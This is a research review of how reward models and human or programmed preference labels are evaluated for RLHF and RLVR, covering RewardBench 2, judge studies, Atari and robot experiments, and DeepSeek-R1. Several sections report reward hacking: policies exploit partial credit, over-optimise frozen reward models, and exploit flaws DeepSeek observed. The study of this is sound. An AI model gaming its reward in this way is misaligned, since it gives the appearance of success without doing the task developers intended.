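|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote of models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Handles a risky request properly | Written rubrics and a manual check |
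| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong responses answered an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | Manual check |

In the first five parts of RewardBench 2, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the right response above each wrong one would succeed on only 73% of prompts. This is one reason scores are lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork's reward model built from Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 on the original and 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

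The ties part tests whether a reward model scores equally good answers similarly, which accuracy doesn't measure. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would teach the policy to always say red. A reward model gets full marks only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. The final score is an unweighted average of the six parts, so the 102 ties prompts together count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

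### A case where accuracy predicted well

Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark against real users' judgments of trained policies. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the chosen one and a randomly ranked one became the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each reward model's comparisons, and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes.

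The best policy reached an Elo rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, even though their reward models were chosen for doing well on the original RewardBench. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, ahead of accuracy on questions with checkable answers. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

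With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means little. Higher accuracy also didn't always produce a better policy. A reward model that agreed with 62.4% of the votes produced a policy rated 1176, while one that agreed with 62.1% produced a policy rated 1204.

The conditions of this experiment also made accuracy more likely to predict policy quality. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena. The reward models scored only responses from the initial model, never new ones from the policy as it trained, so they faced little of the distribution shift that occurs in reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may require different properties in a reward model.

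### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the scores of the responses they picked. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. The researchers had tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

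For reinforcement learning, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and tested it on nine tasks. Its average score before training was 54.1. Each range below gives the lowest and highest results in the group. The two kinds of result come from different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
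|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 scores identified the weak reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels, but did not help to choose among the nine strong ones for PPO. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a policy that scored 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the highest-scoring. For these nine, the published figures give a correlation with RewardBench 2 of about 0.7 for best-of-16 and −0.3 for PPO. With so few models, −0.3 is indistinguishable from zero. The PPO results may have levelled off because the policy, rather than the reward model, was limiting performance.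 All nine are close to the 60.3 that the Tulu developers had reached with DPO.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues had built these reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. They attribute the small gain to this mismatch, even though both models descend from the same Meta base model and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Training a Tulu reward model on prompts from a different source than the policy's also lowered the PPO results, but by less.

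It is unclear why lineage matters. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models gave slightly higher scores to text written by the model they were built from, or by its close relatives. A policy from another family may therefore earn some of its reward by imitating the style that scores higher rather than by improving. The experiment does not test this explanation, and all three mismatched reward models came from one starting model.

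Best-of-n sampling avoids much of the problem because it picks from responses generated by the unchanged policy. It also uses only the order of the scores. PPO uses their size too, and it changes the policy during training, so the reward model keeps having to score new kinds of response.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

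Held-out accuracy does not always predict best-of-n results either. Ma, Gao and colleagues (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026) tested how well reward models recognise what a particular user wants. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and again by the quality of the resulting responses. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with only six models they were too low to distinguish from chance. An AI judge graded the responses, and the policy had only 0.5 billion parameters.

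### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in generative reward models, using their gold model trained on Reddit votes. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict which of two stories the gold model preferred. Some judges answered directly with "A" or "B" and were trained to imitate the gold model's verdicts. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. At every size, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out pairs.

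The researchers then used the judges to train policies to write stories:

1. The policy writes two stories for the same prompt.
2. The judge compares them twice, with the order swapped. If its two verdicts contradict each other, the pair is dropped.
3. A DPO update trains the policy on that preference.
4. The updated policy writes new pairs, and the cycle repeats for about 460 steps.

The researchers saved a sample of stories every 10 training steps. The gold model compared these samples, and each stage of training received an Elo rating based on the results. The table shows the Elo lead of the best stage of training with a direct judge over the best stage with a reasoning judge of the same size.

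| Policy size (parameters) | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
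| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval lies entirely above zero. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained by direct judges also declined less after their peak, losing an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for the others.

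Accuracy also failed to identify the best version of a single judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version.

In one run, a policy's rating by its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the gold model fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Gold ratings peaked sooner for larger policies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

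The intervals in the table reflect chance in the gold model's comparisons but not variation between training runs. Each policy was trained only once, and a second run might have given a different lead. Half of the settings use the same pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in one judge would affect several rows. The two kinds of judge also differ in how they learned as well as in whether they reason, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the worse results.

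The gold model is a bigger concern. It answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges. If direct judges share some of its biases, it will rate policies trained with them highly for reasons unrelated to good writing. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the gold model rated the direct judge's best policy above the competing policy, even though 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy opened with the same line.

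Raychev and colleagues therefore used a much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies in two settings, on 40 prompts each. It chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, 17 of 40 in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. They call this inconclusive, because the 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%. But the gold model's leads in those settings, 135 and 269 points, would imply about 60 wins out of 80, an advantage that the Qwen3 results clearly don't support. No people judged the stories, so we don't know which policies readers would prefer.

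Accuracy still had some predictive value in the experiment, even by the gold model's standard. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge on gold labels raised its accuracy, and its policy's peak rating rose from 476 to 961 for the direct judge and from 542 to 803 for the reasoning judge. Larger direct judges also trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Accuracy was least reliable for comparing judges trained in different ways and for choosing when to stop training a judge.

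### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether a judge's written reasons predict policy quality better than its verdicts do. It first used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

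The judges' reasons differed more than their verdicts. In an example from the paper, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A judge that picks the first because of its bullet points reaches the right verdict, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison. For one benchmark, Gemini combined human annotators' comments. For the other two, it was given the correct label and wrote a justification. Gemini then checked whether each judge's reasoning identified the same decisive difference as the reference. On the benchmark with human comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct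 verdicts that passed, RRM-32B's score fell from 74.7% to 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 74.1% to 44.5%.

Across seven judges, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the benchmark. For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38.

Most of that contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues published average policy scores for the other six, which give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The stricter score, which checks reasons, still predicts better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. The full set shows that accuracy can miss an occasional judge that is very bad to train against.

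Training experiments provide stronger evidence because they change how a judge learns while keeping its starting model the same. Lai and colleagues trained some judges with a reward for any correct verdict and others with a reward only when the reasons also matched the reference. The accuracy column below uses the votes from PPE, and the last column is the policy's average over eight tests, which was 53.9 before training.

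| Judge | Accuracy | Right for a matching reason | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no extra training | 62.2% | 34.1% | 58.1 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for verdicts | 63.7% | 33.5% | 57.6 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 63.6% | 41.4% | 59.7 |
| 14 billion, no extra training | 65.2% | 41.1% | 59.1 |
| 14 billion, rewarded for verdicts | 65.7% | 35.6% | 59.4 |
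| 14 billion, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 65.7% | 48.1% | 61.7 |

At each size, the two trained judges were almost equally accurate, but the one that also learned from reasons produced a policy about 2 points better. Rewarding verdicts alone made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse. Raychev and colleagues also rewarded their reasoning judges only for verdicts, so a similar decline might explain some of their results, although they did not measure it.

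The check depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and also decided which reasons matched them. A judge could lose marks for a valid reason missing from Gemini's explanation, or gain them because its reasoning resembles Gemini's. When people repeated the matching step on 53 examples, Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't test whether Gemini's reference explanations were right. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

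### What to measure besides accuracy

A developer can measure accuracy again on the responses that the policy writes during training. Human labels for 400 fresh comparisons from a checkpoint cost about $400 and give a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall as large as the one in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Counting unsupported tokens is cheaper because it needs no labels, and a sudden rise in the count can show when fresh comparisons are worth buying.

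Frick and colleagues' results support checking accuracy on the weakest category of prompts as well as the average. Within each category, the developer can also examine the reward model's errors to see whether they tend to favour responses with a particular feature, such as length or lists. If a reward model misjudges 20% of pairs and prefers the longer response in nine out of ten of those errors, the policy will probably learn to earn reward by writing longer responses.

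Malik and colleagues cite research by Noam Razin and others, which found that a reward model's usefulness in RLHF also depends on how much its scores vary across a policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose one reward model gives four responses scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53. Both have the same accuracy, and best-of-4 sampling would select the same response with either. But in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, using the second has the same effect as using the first with a penalty 100 times as strong, so the policy would hardly change unless the training code rescales the scores.

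None of these measures replaces a trial run, in which a policy is trained against each of the leading candidate reward models and an independent judge, preferably a group of people, compares the resulting policies. The trial has to be long enough to reveal a decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the decline began after step 320, so a trial that stopped at step 100 would have missed it. The trial also needs several checkpoints, because the ranking can change quickly. In the same experiment, the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led the policy trained with an untrained version of that judge by 577 to 414 at step 450, but trailed it by 501 to 542 at step 460.

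## Do people teach control tasks as well as a programmed reward does?

In video games and simulated robot tasks, a program can measure a policy's performance without paid judges. Researchers can train one policy on people's labels and another on the program's labels, then compare their scores. The two policies often score about the same early in training, but the one trained on people's labels tends to fall behind later. Careless mistakes explain only part of the gap, because people also reward things that the program doesn't.

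### One task, two kinds of label

Each task has a true reward, such as a game's points or a robot's forward speed, which the researchers hide from the policy. They run the usual training cycle, with short clips of the policy's behaviour in place of written responses. For each pair of clips, either a program picks the one with the higher total true reward, or a person watches both and picks one. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. As the policy changes, it produces new clips to label.

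After training, the researchers score both policies by the true reward. Language tasks rarely allow this comparison, because tasks such as summarization have no true reward that a program can compute.

A policy can sometimes learn the goal without any labels. For example, if an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the policy can learn from the ending that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings and blacked out the score on the game screen. They also dropped the robots' penalty for using large forces, because a person watching a clip can't see the forces.

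The comparison still favours the synthetic labels, because they come from the same reward used to score the policies. If people want something other than high reward, a policy that gives them what they want will score lower.

### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

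On most of the robot tasks, 700 human labels were as effective as 350 to 700 programmed ones. Human labels were clearly better on Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of programmed labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer programmed labels (3,300). The researchers suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, labelled inconsistently with one another, and worked at an uneven pace that left some stages of training with few labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

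People taught better than the programmed reward did in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. An untrained policy that presses buttons at random almost never overtakes, so it rarely earns the programmed reward. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which helped the policy learn to overtake.

Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, while the results from the programmed reward are averages of three or five runs. A difference in one game could therefore be due to chance, but the pattern across 15 tasks is more reliable.

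### When partial credit backfires

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. The policies first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 labels.

This time, people did better than the program only in Beamrider, a shooting game. Results were similar in most games, but people did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human advantage in Enduro disappeared. Partial credit had helped the earlier algorithm because it couldn't discover overtaking by itself, but the new one could. Using programmed labels without expert recordings, the new algorithm scored about 1,600 points, compared with zero in the earlier study.

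In other games, partial credit led the policy to learn unwanted behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes gained by dropping the ball, since play restarts with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous temple, annotators punished deaths that the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this made it get stuck repeating the same behaviour.

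Ibarz and colleagues estimate that annotators mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. To see how much this mattered, they added random mistakes to the programmed labels. Error rates of this size made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore can't explain much of the poor results in Pong and Breakout, where the annotators were teaching slightly different behaviour from what the programmed reward favours.

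Some differences between people's labels and the programmed reward's didn't matter. In Q\*bert, the player earns points by changing the colour of tiles. People's labels didn't distinguish between clips with one tile changed and clips with two, but the reward model trained on them still tracked the true score well over longer stretches of play.

### Why labelling has to continue during training

Even perfect labels can produce a bad policy if they all come from the start of training. When Christiano and colleagues collected programmed labels only at the beginning, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

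Ibarz and colleagues saw the same problem when they took finished reward models from successful runs and trained new policies against them without further labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. This is over-optimisation, measured here against the true reward (the game score) instead of a gold model. The problem did not persist when labelling continued, because annotators could mark down each exploit once the policy began using it.

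### Fifty people for every pair

The most thorough comparison is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) at Apple. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips, and the most common answer became the label. People could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. In total, 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 judgments.

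Each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, 100 per round. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000 with no new labels. The table shows each policy's reward as a share of the reward earned at the same stage by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
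| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the program labelled the same clips, so that round best isolates the effect of the labels. People's labels gave better results than the program's on all three tasks. The 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks, because the policy trained on the true reward had barely learned to run by then.

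Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. Early clips show a robot flailing on the ground, and people often rated them equal. The program always picked a winner, even when the difference in reward was tiny and the policy probably learned nothing useful from it.

Agreement with the program is also a poor predictor of how well human labels train a policy. In the first round, people and the program chose the same label for 75% of walking pairs, 71% of standing pairs and 58% of running pairs. Running had the lowest agreement, but the policies trained on human and program labels performed most similarly on that task.

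After the last round, the policies trained on programmed labels moved ahead of those trained on human labels. The human-trained standing policy stayed at about 0.6, while the one trained on programmed labels nearly matched the true reward. A program can still distinguish a good stance from a slightly better one, but Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target.

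Their other measurements fit this explanation only partly. If late clips were harder to judge, people should have disagreed more, but Fleiss' kappa, which like Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On walking, people's labels matched the program's less often in the last two rounds, so people may have agreed with one another on a different idea of walking. When they trained a policy to walk, it ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. On standing, people's labels matched the program's slightly better over time and ties became rarer, yet standing had by far the largest gap, which remains unexplained.

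Taking the most common of 50 answers removes most individual mistakes, so the late gap is unlikely to come from careless labelling. A project with one annotator per pair might do worse. The study repeated training ten times but used one pool of human labels per task, so a second group of annotators could give somewhat different results.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most. After one round, a policy trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, while a policy trained on 100 random pairs scored 0.66 and 0.87. On running, the high-agreement policy scored slightly higher, 1.08 against 1.01. Pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. These results are a reason to be wary of strict filtering, but only 173 pairs were usable, so even the high-agreement group contained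 many pairs that divided people.

### Simulated teachers with human faults

Few teams can collect 280,000 judgments. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offer a cheaper test, a set of programs that label clips imperfectly. Each program has one fault:

| Teacher | How it differs from a perfect program |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often gets close pairs wrong |
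| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its choices |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 90% of the weight of the next one |
| Tying | Calls a tie when the two rewards are close |
| Skipping | Refuses to label a pair if neither clip earns enough |

The short-sighted teacher imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

The tying and skipping teachers use a threshold equal to 10% of the reward an average clip from the current policy earns, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. If the policy earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and the threshold is 3. The tying teacher calls a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 3, and the skipping teacher skips a pair when both clips earn less than 3.

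Lee and colleagues at Berkeley tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Ties and skips did not cause this problem, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they led to better policies than perfect labels did. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' explanation of why people did well in the first round.

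The damage from 10% mistakes seems to conflict with Ibarz and colleagues' finding that such errors hardly matter in most Atari games. The number of labels may be one reason. Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800, while the walking tasks in *B-Pref* used at most 2,000, which leaves fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues' method of allowing for random answers barely helped in *B-Pref*.

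Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the *B-Pref* method to alter 16% or 28% of its labels. It also simulates several users who give different weights to three features of a robot's behaviour. This second step matters because none of the faults in the table would make a teacher value hitting the ball above scoring, so a method can pass every *B-Pref* test and still fail with annotators who have a different goal.

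### Do people add up rewards?

All these programs judge a clip by the reward earned within it, and the usual reward model assumes that people do the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that a clip's actions threw away. When actions have predictable results,

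regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

Here V is the most reward the policy could still earn from a given position. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is the best available.

Take a delivery van six moves from its destination. Each move costs $1 and arriving earns $50, so the starting position is worth $44.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Value of the end position | Regret |
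|---|---|---|---|
| A: the van drives two moves away and collects two $1 coins | $0 | $42 | $2 |
| B: the van drives two moves towards the destination | −$2 | $46 | $0 |

A's summed reward is 2 points higher than B's, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A. A's regret is also 2 points higher, and because lower regret is better, using regret in the formula gives A only a 12% chance. Most people would probably choose B, because they can see where the van is supposed to go.

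Knox and colleagues tested this with people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the rules of a similar delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and then compared pairs of short clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

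With fewer than about 100 preferences, reward models based on regret led to near-perfect policies more often than those based on summed reward. With about 180 or more, both kinds always did. Knox and colleagues collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

Summed reward has another weakness when episodes can vary in length. If two clips are equally long, adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both totals by the same amount and changes no preferences. But the van then earns $1 per move instead of paying $1, so it does best by never arriving. A reward model can therefore fit all the labels and still teach the van to avoid its destination. Regret doesn't have this problem, because it depends on which decisions are best, and the added reward changes that. Fixing the length of every episode, as Christiano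 and colleagues did, also avoids the problem.

One drawback of regret is that the reward model needs an estimate of the best possible future from each position, which is easy to calculate on a small grid but hard for a walking robot. Using regret also assumes that people can recognise a good decision.

People may also depart from adding up in other ways. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) points out that people's view of one moment may depend on what came before. For instance, treasure might count only if the player already has the key, or a viewer might remember mainly the best moment and the ending. The paper's reward model keeps a running memory of the clip and recovered such rules well, but it learned them from programmed labels, so the experiment doesn't tell us how often people judge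 this way.

If people judge by regret, part of their apparent weakness as teachers may come from the assumption, built into the reward model, that they judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many studies of real human preferences make this assumption. Metcalf and colleagues made it too, and no one has rerun their comparison with a regret model.

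Instructions also affect how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which pushes them towards judging by summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested such influences in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing participants each clip's regret or summed reward made their choices follow that measure closely, and so did training them to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some settings. Training may not carry over to new tasks, though. When participants had to apply what they had learned to a different game, one of the two measures no longer affected their choices, possibly because the work was too tiring.

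### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually develop a method with programmed labels, then run a smaller test with human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical. Its policies learn from a fixed set of recordings, so nobody labels new behaviour during training. Across seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with programmed labels and 75.5 with human labels.

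Most of that difference comes from a two-legged walking robot. On one of its two datasets, human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8, a drop of about five standard errors. That is a large loss, though the paper calls the drop on this robot slight. On the other dataset, the score fell from 66.3 to 59.4, which could be chance. Results were close on the remaining five datasets, which include four robot-arm tasks labelled by people with no background in robotics.

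Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the loss on the walking robot. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which uses labels from the same collection, reports that domain experts made the labels by following written criteria. But they labelled only 100 pairs for most of the datasets, so a few unusual choices could have had a large effect.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well a programmed reward matches human judgment. The researchers' hand-written reward for drone aerobatics agreed with people only 60.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human choices, but the researchers also argue that smoothness, timing and style are hard to put into a formula. They used preferences to teach a real 220-gram drone a vertical figure of eight.

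The paper's training method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard method. It is therefore better at recovering a known reward from comparisons. People may not like the flying better, though, because performance was scored with the hand-written reward, which often doesn't match their preferences.

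## When can a checkable reward replace a preference-trained one?

A checkable reward can replace a preference-trained one when a program can test nearly everything the developer cares about. Competition mathematics comes close, because comparing the final answer with a known one catches most failures. Most chatbot requests don't meet this condition, since no program can test, for example, whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For many tasks in between, such as medical questions, developers now write lists of criteria and have an AI judge apply them.

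### One maths problem, two rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on rewards computed by a program. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes it as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model. For a maths problem, the function compares the policy's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the policy's code on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. For a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

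Liu and colleagues demonstrate their reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on a word problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits them equally with her two siblings, so each person gets (12 − 4 + 1) / 3 = 3 apples. The five answers below and the reward model's scores are invented.

| Answer | Program's reward | Resulting push | Reward model's score | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
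| A: correct working, ends with "3" | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 1.21 |
| B: clear and friendly, but forgets Jane and ends with "4.5" | 0 | −1.22 | 3 | 0.28 |
| C: only "3" | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | −0.65 |
| D: "12 ÷ 4 = 3", ends with "3" | 1 | 0.82 | −1 | −1.58 |
| E: correct working, but "three" is buried in a sentence | 0 | −1.22 | 4 | 0.74 |

The "push" columns use the formula from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

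The program rewards D's nonsense and penalises E for its format. The reward model scores both sensibly, but it makes the wrong answer B more likely and the right answer C less likely. The program's mistakes come from a rule that the developer can read and change, while the reward model's come from what it learned from its comparisons, which is much harder to inspect.

If all five answers had passed, the program would have given them equal rewards, and none of them would have changed the policy. The policy therefore learns nothing from the program's rewards on questions it always or never gets right. A reward model would still rank the five answers, so training would keep changing the policy's style after the maths was correct.

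### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, without human demonstrations of reasoning or a learned reward model. Its reward added a score for a correct answer to a score for putting the reasoning between set markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

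DeepSeek gives two reasons for using rules. Its researchers had found that policies exploit flaws in learned reward models during large-scale training, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline. As evidence of hacking, the researchers show a run in which a helpfulness reward model's score rose while the policy got worse at competitive programming. That reward model was trained to judge general helpfulness, so the run doesn't show that one trained to recognise correct solutions would fail the same way.

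R1-Zero also had faults that its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model did poorly at tasks such as writing. For the second model, R1, the researchers added another programmed reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

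For general helpfulness, the researchers returned to a preference-trained reward model. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and kept the overall lengths of winning and losing responses similar. They trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

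Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version, give scores before and after each stage:

| Test | Reasoning stage, programmed rewards | Final stage, both kinds of reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
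| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

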